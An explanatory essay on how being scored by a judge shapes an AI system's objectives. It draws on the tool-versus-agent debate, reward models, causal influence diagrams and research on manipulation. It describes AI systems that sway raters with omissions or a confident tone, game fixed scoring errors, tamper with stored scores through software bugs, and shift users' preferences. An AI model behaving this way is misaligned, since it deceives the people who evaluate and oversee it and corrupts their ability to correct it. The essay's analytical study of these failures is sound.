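# Whether every judged AI output acts on its judge, and which evaluation designs limit that influence

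## Tools, agents and scored outputs

Many AI systems only produce text, such as answers, computer programs, proofs or plans. A person may then mark the text, a second AI model may compare it with another draft, or a test program may accept or reject it. Developers use these assessments to train the system and to choose which of its drafts to deliver, and customers use them to decide what to buy. AI safety researchers disagree about how being assessed affects a system that can only write. Some think the system remains an instrument, like a very capable calculator. Others think scoring gives every text a purpose in the world, which is to bring about a high mark.

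A *judge* is the person, language model or program that scores an output. A *judged output* is a deliverable whose score somebody uses to train, select or reward the system that made it.

### The hope that tools would be safe

In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell discussed AI risk with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was concerned that a very capable AI might pursue a goal of its own at humanity's expense. Karnofsky wondered why anyone would need to build a system with goals. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records his alternative, a system "simply designed to report" what would follow from different actions. He sketched it as two lines of code, one to compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and one to print that prediction.

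A year later, Karnofsky (2012) turned this into a definition in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk. He wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, reporting what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably produce, and which other actions also do well on P.

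Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores each possible route on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but he argued that no such function drives it, so it has "no reason to try to 'trick' me".

Karnofsky hoped a tool would be safer partly because nothing happens until a person decides to act. He also saw no reason to expect its summaries to deceive. Neither step of its program is an instruction to maximise anything, so he thought it a category error to describe the program as wanting something. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first by mistake, but users could inspect the reasoning of even a very powerful one without fearing that it was misleading them on purpose.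 He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and that this should be the default picture of advanced AI.

Tallinn had already objected that someone could turn the reporting system into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that automatically carried out its answers. He also suspected that a system built only to answer might still have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. Others criticised the summary step, which Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, considered nearly all of the problem.

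Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools would not stay tools even if they were safe. The first reason is economic. If a person who approves each trade accounts for half of a trading system's delay, better software can at most double the system's speed, and a competitor who removes the person wins. The second is that a system that can choose which data to gather, or how long to compute, will tend to learn more than one that takes its data as given. Since an agent can always just report, Gwern reasons that it should at least match the tool, given enough experience to learn when acting does not help. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a similar progression in office automation. Administrators first write a script that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, they give it the power to act with as little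 human input as possible. These arguments concern what owners will do with their tools, and they leave open the case of a system that only ever outputs text, which somebody then scores.

### Two kinds of objective

For that case it helps to set aside who carries out the action and look at what the objective depends on.

An *output-directed objective* depends only on properties of the output. A proof of a stated theorem is a clear example. It succeeds if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and the last line is the theorem. A program can check this, and the proof is valid even if nobody reads it.

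Whether a *world-directed objective* is met depends on the deliverable's effects on the world, including the judge. For example, an election campaign's speeches and leaflets succeed if enough people vote as the campaign wants. The same leaflets can succeed in one town and fail in the next, so nobody could tell from the text alone whether the campaign had met its objective.

Let $y$ be the deliverable and $w(y)$ the state of the world after it is delivered. An output-directed objective has the form $f(y)$, and a world-directed one has the form $g(w(y))$.

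Accuracy needs a word of its own. Whether a report on a bridge is accurate depends on the bridge as well as on the words, so it may look like a fact about the world. But the condition of the bridge on the day of inspection was settled before anybody read the report, and nothing that the report causes can make it more accurate. Accuracy of this kind belongs with the output-directed objectives. (Forecasts are harder, because a forecast can alter the thing it predicts.)

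This distinction differs from Karnofsky's. A theorem prover that runs unattended for a week and launches its own searches acts a great deal, though its objective may concern only the proof. A program that only prints leaflets acts very little, but it may choose them by predicted vote share. Google Maps, as usually described, acts little and has a narrow objective. One participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described its goal as making the pixels on the screen represent the shortest route. Under that goal, states of the world that differ only outside those pixels count as equally good.

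The difficult cases are those in which the objective includes the reaction of the person reading the output. Commenters under *Tools versus agents* discussed the example of an AI asked how to build a sturdy bridge over a river. It could rank plans by how sturdy the bridge would be if someone built it to plan, or by how likely a sturdy bridge is to be there after the operators have read the list. Both methods produce the same kind of list, but the second makes the operators' reaction part of P, so a plan can rank higher because it is easy to accept.

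The terms output-directed and world-directed are not standard. Writers on AI alignment more often distinguish preferences over outcomes, or future states of the world, from preferences over trajectories, which can also concern what a system does along the way, such as telling the truth now regardless of the consequences. The two distinctions match only roughly. For example, a finished proof is part of the future world, so a preference that such a proof exist is a preference over outcomes, even though it concerns only the text.

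### From a score to a training signal

Suppose an AI system receives photographs, crack measurements and load records from a bridge inspection and writes a two-page report on whether the bridge needs repair. A reviewer who cannot inspect the bridge scores the report from 0 to 10, using only those two pages.

People commonly use such a score in three ways. The first is to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The system drafts several reports on the same bridge, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make the wording of above-average reports more probable and the wording of below-average reports less probable, roughly in proportion to the gap. If the average is 6, a report that scored 9 is reinforced with a strength of 3, and one that scored 4 is discouraged with a strength of 2. The training program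 receives the score without the reviewer's reasons, so whatever earned the 9 becomes more frequent, whether it was a clear table of crack widths or a confident tone.

The operator can also use the score to choose among finished drafts, without changing the model's weights. Suppose the system writes 16 reports and the operator delivers the one with the highest score. On average, that report scores higher than about 94% of what the system would write for this request (with $n$ independent drafts and no ties, the fraction is $n/(n+1)$). More drafts, like more rounds of training, increase *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring outputs.

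A score can also decide what a client accepts. A roads department might pay for any report that gets at least a 7 and send back the rest. The score doesn't have to change the system directly, because the vendor notices which version gets its reports accepted and keeps that version. Over enough contracts, this also selects systems by score, though more slowly and less systematically.

The source of the scores varies more. When a company trains a model on human ratings, it pays raters or collects judgments from its users. A rater typically reads a request with two answers and marks the better one, because people tend to compare two texts more consistently than they rate one on a scale. The rater has the text, a set of guidelines and limited time, but usually can't examine what the answer is about, such as the bridge, the patient in a medical question or the full codebase in a programming one.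 The company can use these ratings to update the model's weights directly, but a training run can use far more scores than people can supply.

Hence *reward models*, which stand in for the raters during training. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to return a single number $r$ for a text. They fit it to the raters' comparisons, commonly on the assumption that a rater prefers text $a$ to text $b$ with probability

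$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If two outputs have the same score $r$, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then scores new outputs without raters, and training makes outputs with a high $r$ more likely. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the comparisons cover only certain kinds of text and $r$ becomes unreliable elsewhere. Fitting does not distinguish good reasons for a rater's choice from bad ones, so if raters favoured longer reports regardless of content, the best-fitting $r$ will rise with length.

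A *model judge* can work without a new set of human ratings. The developer gives a general-purpose language model the request, the output and written criteria, and asks it for a score or for the better of two drafts. This is easy to set up, and the developer can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. How the model applies those instructions still depends on its training, which has often included human ratings.

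### The report or the reviewer

In Karnofsky's example, Google Maps scores routes before the user sees anything, and the user's opinion of the display plays no part in P. The bridge reviewer, by contrast, scores the display. The two pages are both the result of the system's calculation and its summary for the reader, and the score applies to the summary, the part of the process that Karnofsky saw no reason to distrust.

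For a reviewer with settled habits, that score is a function of the text, $J(y)$, so it looks output-directed, a property of the pages like their length. But the score exists only because the report caused an event in the world: a person read the pages, formed an impression and wrote down a number.

Observing the system may not reveal which description fits. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it is optimising for that goal predicts its behaviour. In their example, a mouse heading for cheese in a maze could be after cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to hunger. They find no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. For instance, a system could aim for "an accurate report" or "an accurate report that the reviewer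 will like", and while the reviewer likes accurate reports, both goals predict the same report.

Looking inside the system did not help in their small test. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. These were toy networks, so the result is weak evidence about what researchers might find in a large language model. From all this they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if they are right about goals in general, the two hypotheses about the bridge report predict different text wherever an accurate report would differ from one that wins approval, and one can compare those predictions with what the system writes.

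Suppose that two drafts both recommend replacing a bearing. One adds that two of the eight corrosion readings are missing, so the estimate is uncertain. The other leaves this out and reads better. The reviewer, who can learn about the missing readings only from the report, gives the first draft a 6 and the second an 8. The developer then trains a system on thousands of scores like these. This raises the question of whether the resulting system's objective concerns the report itself or its effect on the reviewer.

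## The argument that every scored output acts on its judge

The argument that scores like the bridge reviewer's give a system an objective in the world has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A judge who has read the output produces the score.
2. Training or selection favours outputs with high scores.
3. The judge's verdict depends on more than the quality of the output.
4. So some outputs score higher than better ones, because of their effect on the judge.
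5. So the objective that the scores define is partly about the state of the world, since the judge is part of the world.

The last line describes the objective that the scoring sets up. Whether a system trained this way comes to aim at its score is a separate question. The argument applies even if nobody wants a persuasive system. If a developer wants only good bridge reports but can measure their quality only by asking a reviewer, the premises already hold.

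### Seductive summaries

Armstrong made an early version of this argument in *Tools versus agents*. He assumed a superintelligent AI that has only the objectives people give it, works out the best plans and summarises them for its operators. He expected the plans themselves to mean little to a human reader: implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician. The operators would have to choose plans by their summaries, so somebody would have to specify what a good summary is.

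One possible standard is that people will later agree that the summary was good. Armstrong pointed out that, depending on how agreement is defined, the top plan could be to kill all humans, with the summary "cure all humans". The AI could also plan to take over the world and rewire human minds until they approve of the summary. He thought any standard based on human reactions was open to plans like these. He was no more hopeful about an objective definition, because the AI would suppress whatever the definition left out, such as human autonomy. People also couldn't compare sample summaries and pick the better ones, since they wouldn't know what was being summarized.

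Armstrong reached a similar worry by considering which plans a tool would propose. He imagined a plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out. A tool would not propose it, because people would grow suspicious and stop after the first two deaths, so the plan would be a poor way to achieve anything. The tool would instead propose plans that people never want to stop, at least until it is too late, which Armstrong describes as "ultimately seductive to the human race".

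A commenter under the essay noted that if the operators' receptiveness counts towards a plan's merit, the AI may do better with misleading plans, but it would gain nothing from a plan to kill everyone if the operators would reject it. Another participant objected that a tool doesn't try to maximise P, the quantity by which Karnofsky's tool ranks plans, and only reports which plans have a high P. The commenter replied that the important question is how P depends on the plan. If P includes the operators' response to seeing the plan, the plan's value depends on the consequences of producing it. Leaving that response out makes a good plan harder to define, the commenter said, because consequences are the natural thing to measure.

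The bridge reviewer's score is a P that consists entirely of a reader's response. Armstrong's AI would have to predict that response before answering, whereas a training program can adjust the weights after the reader responds. The AI in the bridge example also only has to be able to leave out a sentence, not rewire minds as in Armstrong's examples.

### When the premises hold

The premise that a judge reads the output before scoring it is true of the bridge report but not of every scored output. Another commenter under Armstrong's essay cited spam filters as highly capable systems to which it makes no sense to ascribe intentions. Suppose a developer trains a filter on mail that people have already sorted. A small program compares the filter's answer with the recorded label and scores the match. The people gave their verdicts before the filter produced any output, so its output can't change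 those verdicts.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar case, in which a model predicts university applicants' grades and is scored on its accuracy. In that analysis, the prediction affects the accuracy but not the grade. In both cases the output still acts on whatever compares it with the standard, but it can't influence the people whose verdicts or performance set that standard. Developers can't use this method for most bridge reports, essays or plans, because nobody has recorded the right answer in advance. They have to ask for a judgment afterwards.

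The premise about training or selection follows from the definition of a judged output. A score that nobody uses exerts no optimisation pressure, however the judge arrived at it.

The remaining premise is that the verdict depends on more than quality. For a judge who sees only the text, this must be true whenever quality depends on facts outside the text. Let $b$ be the facts about a bridge and its inspection, $q(y, b)$ the quality of report $y$ on that bridge, and $J(y)$ the reviewer's score. Suppose inspectors took all eight corrosion readings at one bridge ($b_1$) but only six at another ($b_2$). The same two-page report, with no mention of missing readings, might be complete for the first bridge and incomplete for the second. Then $q(y, b_1) > q(y, b_2)$, but the reviewer gives $J(y)$ both times, so her score must be wrong for at least one of them.

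She could mark down every report that doesn't confirm that the readings are complete, but a report that falsely confirmed it would then get the higher mark. Armstrong saw the same difficulty with people comparing summaries of plans they can't read. The difficulty disappears if the reviewer can open the inspection file, and it doesn't arise for a formal proof of a stated theorem, because everything that bears on the proof's validity is on the page.

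The first conclusion follows from this premise only if the verdict depends on a factor besides quality that the text can affect and that favours some texts over others. Otherwise, the factor can't lift a worse report over a better one. For example, a reviewer who has just come back from holiday may give every report an extra point. Her verdict then depends on something besides quality, but no report gains an advantage because they all get the point.

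*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. That decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would like to control it, but putting a lecture online doesn't change who is ill. Similarly, a report can affect the reviewer's impression of it but not her holiday.

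### Three reports on one bridge

Suppose the system can write three reports on the bridge with the missing readings. A report's quality is the mark it would get from a competent reviewer who has the full inspection file and judges only how good the report is. Its swaying figure is how many points higher or lower the actual reviewer's mark is.

| Report | Quality | Swaying | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
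| Careful: recommends a new bearing and mentions the two missing readings | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Smooth: recommends a new bearing and doesn't mention them | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| Soothing: calls the bridge sound and praises the department's maintenance | 1 | +4 | 5 |

The smooth report wins. The careful report is the best of the three, but it loses a point because the reviewer mistakes its candour for hesitation. The soothing report sways her most, but its quality is too low for it to win. A worse report beats a better one exactly when the difference in how much they sway the reviewer is larger than the difference in quality. The smooth report sways her by 4 points more than the careful one and is 2 points lower in quality.

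If the developer trains on these three scores by comparing each with their average of about 6.3, training reinforces the smooth report with a strength of about 1.7. It discourages the soothing report with a strength of 1.3, as the developer would want, but it also discourages the careful report, the best of the three, with a strength of 0.3.

The result depends on the invented figures. If the reviewer were half as easy to sway, the careful and smooth reports would tie at 6.5, and if she were even harder to sway, the careful one would win. With the original figures, the careful report would also win if the system never produced the smooth one, since it beats the soothing one 6 to 5. So the premises allow a worse report to win, but whether one does depends on how far the reviewer can be swayed and which reports the system can write.

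### Control incentives

Everitt and colleagues provide a formal way to ask whether a system could gain by influencing a particular thing. They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect nodes that stand for decisions, utility (the quantity the decision-maker is supposed to maximise), and all other variables. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when deciding. Any other arrow means that one variable can causally affect another. The arrows never form a loop.

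For the bridge report, the decision $D$ is which report to deliver, $X$ is the reviewer's state of mind after reading it, and the utility $U$ is the score:

$$D \;(\text{report}) \longrightarrow X \;(\text{reviewer's impression}) \longrightarrow U \;(\text{score})$$

To find out whether influence over $X$ matters to the score, one imagines a slightly odd situation. The system delivers its chosen report, but the reviewer ends up with the impression that some other report $d$ would have left. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the score she gives in that situation. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$, or control incentive for short, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

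$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$$

A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the system observes. Those observations, written $\mathbf{pa}^D$, are the inspection records here. Carey and colleagues state explicitly in their earlier version that one alternative $d$ is enough.

In the three-report example, the optimal policy delivers the smooth report and scores 8. If the system delivered the smooth report but the reviewer had the impression that the careful report leaves, she would give it a 6. Because these scores differ, there is a control incentive on her impression.

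The numbers are often unknown, but Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem that requires only the arrows. A diagram with a single decision *admits* a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists in at least one model that fits the diagram.

If no path leads from the decision to $X$, choosing $d$ doesn't change $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't change the utility. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$, so there is no incentive. The rest of the proof requires constructing a model in which the incentive exists. For the simple chain above, suppose the decision is 0 or 1, $X$ copies the decision and $U$ copies $X$. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility would be 0 if $X$ took the value it would have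 had under 0.

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to a program that recommends posts and whose utility is the number of clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the changed opinions. The researchers suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case a recommender could get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong feelings. The opinions the user held before seeing the posts also affect the clicks, but no post can alter them, so the diagram admits no control incentive on those.

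When a judge reads an output and then scores it, a diagram of the process contains a path from the output through the judge to the score. This is the formal version of the claim that a scored output acts on its judge. The claim is weaker than it may sound, because the same diagram also fits a reviewer who gives everything a 7 without reading it. Her impression of the output doesn't affect the score, so there is no control incentive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but can't show that one is present.

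The three nodes also fit a perfect reviewer, whose marks always equal the quality. The optimal policy then delivers the careful report and scores 7. The reviewer would give a 5 if she had the impression that the smooth report leaves, so there is a control incentive on her impression too. But the policy can raise its score through her impression only by writing a better report. The formal notion therefore covers informing a judge as well as swaying one. It doesn't by itself show that worse outputs will beat better ones, because that conclusion rests on the premise that the verdict depends on more than quality.

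Everitt and colleagues say that results based only on causal structure can't compare the strength of different incentives. The causal path is the same whether a reviewer adds 3 points for a confident tone or a hundredth of a point, so the difference has to be measured. Carey and colleagues add that an incentive predicts behaviour only imperfectly, and only if we assume the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

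### Would a calculator count?

Everything people read has effects. A calculator that displays 391 changes what its user believes about 17 times 23, and perhaps what she orders, builds or pays. If acting on a reader is enough to make an objective world-directed, calculators have world-directed objectives, and the term no longer distinguishes a calculator from an election campaign.

The definition of a control incentive leaves out most such effects, because an effect counts only if it lies on a route to the utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may push some variable in a particular way without there being a control incentive on it. If the variable leads to no utility node, the change is a side effect. The purpose of this restriction is already clear in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), where an incentive is meant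 to help predict what an agent does, so the term should apply only to things the agent can influence. The calculator's program has to get the arithmetic right, and no arrow runs from the user's belief to the correctness of the answer, because 391 is right whatever she makes of it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) simulates a recommender that influences its users both with and without an incentive to do so. The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever topics they are shown. Their preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose topics at random and had nothing to gain from the drift. They drifted further under ordinary training than under path-specific objectives, which disregard gains made by changing users' preferences.

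Farquhar and colleagues caution that removing a system's incentive to influence something makes the system safe only if its incidental influence on that thing is unlikely to do harm. In their simulation, accurate recommendations changed people's tastes whether or not the recommender had an incentive to change them. An output-directed system can likewise leave its readers worse off. The distinction between output-directed and world-directed objectives only identifies which effects the objective rewards.

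This reply works for a calculator that nobody scores. But if a manufacturer keeps whichever designs buyers rate highest, the display affects the rating through the buyer's impression. If buyers dislike error messages, a calculator that answers 0 when somebody divides by zero might get better ratings than one that reports an error. The manufacturer could replace the buyers with a test program that compares each answer with a table of correct ones, but the answer would still affect the score through the program's memory.

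So where outputs are scored, the objection is largely right. Every scored output acts on its judge, including the answers of a calculator under test, but knowing this tells us very little about the calculator. The test program differs from the buyers because its verdict depends only on quality, as long as the table has no mistakes and covers every question that matters, and the program compares answers correctly. The buyers' verdict also depends on other things.

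### Would a judge who never changes count?

Another objection is that if the reviewer never changes how she reads, her score $J(y)$ is a fixed function of the text, just as word count is. Optimising a report for word count would plainly be output-directed, and optimising it for $J$ seems to be too.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, who is playing a video game that he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. For him, the game is a function $f$ that turns button presses into pictures, and playing well means finding the input with the best result, $\arg\max_a f(a)$. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the environment she is trying to change and has no such function to work with. According to the objection, a system that writes for an unchanging reviewer is in Alexei's position. It searches for a text with a high value of $J$, and it doesn't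 matter that a person computes that value.

But an objective can be a function of the input and still concern the world. A world-directed objective $g(w(y))$ is also a function of $y$ whenever the world responds to each deliverable in a fixed way. If the voters in a town had fixed habits, a campaign's share of the vote would be a fixed function of its leaflets. By the objection's reasoning, the campaign's objective would then concern only the leaflets, even though the campaign is trying to win votes. Similarly, given the game, Alexei's result depends only on which buttons he presses, but he presses them to affect what happens in the game.

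A better test is to keep the text the same and change the judge. A proof's validity and a report's word count don't depend on who reads them, but the smooth report's score falls from 8 to 5 if the reviewer has the inspection file. The other 3 points therefore came from what the first reviewer didn't know.

The reviewer's beliefs can also change while her habits stay fixed. Before reading the smooth report, she has no view of the repair estimate, and afterwards she thinks it is firmer than it is. That change is the $X$ in the diagram, and it happens even if she will read the next report in the same way. If she also approves the repair budget, her mistaken belief has consequences well beyond the score.

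A defender of the objection could answer that, if the judge is truly fixed, the disagreement is only about words. This is partly right, because a system that searches for texts with a high $J$ would deliver the same reports as one that searches for ways to impress this reviewer, much as Rajcic and Søgaard found for other pairs of goals. But for the same reason, calling the objective output-directed should not reassure us, since the smooth report gets the higher score under either description.

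The objection is right that a fixed judge rules out some kinds of influence. If the reviewer never changes, a report can't gain anything by lowering her standards or by winning her trust for next month's report. Those gains require a judge who carries something over from one reading to the next, as people usually do. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 follow-up to Armstrong's essay, warns that a tool's plan might include getting its users to consult it often and always follow its advice. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes a related worry of Bostrom's, that a system built to answer questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. The theorem can cover such cases if the single decision is the choice of a policy for the whole series of reports. The reviewer's later standards then lie on a path from that decision to the total score.

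A program that its developers freeze before training comes much closer to a fixed $J(y)$ than any person does. It gives a text the same score every time, so no output can gain by tiring or persuading it. But a person may notice after ten smooth reports that none of them mentions missing data, whereas the frozen program will overrate the thousandth such report as much as the first, and training will keep reinforcing reports of that kind.

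## Informing a judge and swaying a judge

The reviewer has to read a report before she can score it, and reading it changes what she thinks about the bridge. If that influence were itself a fault, a perfect report would have the same fault as a misleading one. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss proposals to count all intentional influence on people as manipulation. They find this too broad, and give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a system is designed to change what students believe.

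An output *informs* a judge if it raises its score by letting her see quality it has, and *sways* her if it changes its score in ways that don't reflect its quality.

### A test for the difference

One can tell informing from swaying in a particular case by asking whether the judge would keep the change in score after learning everything relevant. Suppose a feature of a report, such as a table, an omission or a tone of voice, earns it extra points. The reviewer then gets the inspection file and learns which features moved her mark and how the system uses them in its other reports. She marks the report again, considering only how good it is. Any extra points she takes back came from swaying her, and the rest came from informing her.

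Write $J_K(y)$ for the mark she would give with all this knowledge. Her actual mark is then

$$J(y) = J_K(y) + s(y)$$

where $s(y)$ is the swaying figure from the example with three reports.

Most definitions of manipulation require more than this test does. Carroll and colleagues find four elements in them: an incentive to influence people, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. They say a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. They report no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, and they expect people to disagree, based on their values, about which influence is harmful. The test requires neither intent nor harm. The smooth report gets its 3 undeserved points whether the system planned the omission or training produced it by accident. The test is closer to a condition in *Evaluating Language Models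 for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), where rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

No judge can learn everything relevant, but researchers have tried giving judges some of it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) argue that raters often score an answer by predicting what will happen if someone follows it, and that the answer itself can distort the prediction. They therefore show raters simulated outcomes before asking for a score. In a theoretical analysis, they find that this reduces the distortion even when the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. The bridge reviewer might see a simulated repair in which the missing readings lead to an unexpected bill, and give the smooth report a lower score, though she would learn only about problems that the simulation included.

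One can also compare the judge with a reader who responds only to relevant information. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a "rational bot" that changes its choice only when it receives the specific information it needs. Human persuaders and OpenAI's model o3 both won over human targets far more often than the same information would have won over the bot. The difference is only a rough measure of swaying, because the researchers had to infer what the people in their last experiment valued, and some of those people may have agreed for good reasons that did not apply to the bot.

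### Hard cases

A reviewer scoring an AI system's two-page bridge inspection report should give points for clear writing, because an engineer has to act on the report. But she may also give points for care because she takes the clear writing as a sign of a careful inspection. If she learned that the system writes just as clearly about careless inspections, she would let the points for clarity stand and take back the points for care. The same paragraph can both inform and sway her, and her total score doesn't show how many points came from each.

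A summary can sway the reviewer even if every sentence in it is true. All summaries leave things out, but learning about the missing readings would change her mark, while learning that the summary omitted the colour of the paint would not. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

Rules based on wording have trouble with such cases. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents influence one another, counts citing credible experts as persuasion, but not plain factual argument or accurate citation of evidence. Such rules make it easier to label messages consistently. For scoring, though, a selective list of facts may sway a reviewer, and the best information she gets may be the opinion of an engineer who has examined the bearing.

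Alarm is similar. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in language models, lists "false urgency" as a strategy in which the AI uses phrases such as "must act immediately" to deprive the user of time to reflect and cross-check. An accurate report that a bearing is about to fail might use the same phrase and leave the reader just as little time. The reviewer would take back the points for urgency unless the danger was real.

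Pictures make it harder to tell informing from swaying. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with emotional framing, which can work through cues unrelated to an argument's merits. Yet Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic warnings about smoking don't seem clearly manipulative, though they may tell smokers nothing new. One explanation is that a smoker can know the risk but give it too little weight, and the picture moves her closer to the weight she would give it on reflection. Learning everything relevant therefore has to include appreciating how much it matters. A photograph of a collapsed bridge in a report on minor corrosion, by contrast, would lead the reader to give the corrosion more weight than she would on reflection.

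A confident tone is evidence that a report is correct if the system sounds sure only when it is right. If the system sounds sure about everything, the reviewer learns nothing from its tone, but she may still give the report an extra point. Carroll and colleagues mention raters' approval of the tone as a possible reason why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. A single report can't show whether a system's confidence is informative. If a confident report turns out to be correct, the reviewer might let its mark stand until she learns that the system would have sounded just as sure if it had been wrong.

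She may also accept a correct argument for a bad reason. Suppose she can't follow a correct load calculation but accepts it because the report cites a famous engineer. Full knowledge wouldn't change her total, since the calculation deserves the points she gave it. So $s(y)$ is zero, and the report misleads nobody about this bridge. But training reinforces citing the engineer along with calculating correctly, and the next report may cite the same engineer in support of a wrong calculation. Checking that the total is right is therefore not enough, because a correct score can still train a system to sway its judge.

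### Four effects on a judge

An undeserved score can arise in four ways, which are easy to confuse because the number looks the same in each case.

The output may exploit a *fixed error*. Suppose the reviewer gives an extra point to any report longer than 900 words. A system can gain the point by writing more, without changing her view of the bridge or how she marks the next report. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this gaming, where the system finds something the scoring rule wrongly rewards but doesn't change the rule.

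The output may instead change the judge's *belief about this item*, as the smooth report does when it makes the repair estimate seem firmer than it is. The reviewer's standards are sound, but she applies them to a false impression of the estimate. Everitt and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a small simulated world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can stick fake diamonds on the lens, so a correct counting rule produces a wrong count.

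A change in the judge's *lasting standards* affects later scores too. If fifty reports in a row describe missing readings as routine, the reviewer may stop marking reports down for them, including reports from other vendors. If the developer trains a reward model on her marks, the model will learn the new standard too.

Finally, a system may tamper with the *record*, for instance by changing a 6 to a 9 in the file where the scores are stored. This needs no effect on the reviewer's opinions. It may seem impossible for a system that only produces text, but Everitt and colleagues describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. They suggest that a capable agent could use it to raise its score directly. A scoring program with a comparable bug in the part that reads the text would be open to the same attack. (They use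 "tampering" more widely, to include the fake diamonds and influence on the feedback that trains a reward function.)

These kinds of influence need different remedies. The reviewer can correct her belief about the bridge by checking the inspection file, but to remove the bonus for length, somebody has to point out her habit. She could detect an altered record by checking it against her own notes. Changed standards are harder to correct, because the reviewer who would have to correct them has herself changed.

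### When the judge's standards change

Suppose the reviewer used to take off two points for missing readings and, after a year of the system's reports, takes off none. She may have learned that such gaps rarely matter when a bearing needs replacing anyway, or she may have tired of objecting to them. If she now learned everything relevant and marked the old reports again, she might well defend her new standard, even though she got it from the reports.

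Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. The usual model of training has one fixed reward function. They let it depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. $R_\theta$ is the reward function that the person has in state $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the set of states the person could reach. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy $\pi$ satisfies

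$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the AI does. In words, no way of behaving is best by the standards of every person that this person might become.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of seeing conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure converts him, and he then rates further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step therefore converts him against his initial wishes, and he is pleased about it afterwards.

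In their other example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it does, she works out, feels energised and is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the system to convert Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the numbers can treat them differently. People tell them apart by what they know about exercise and conspiracy theories.

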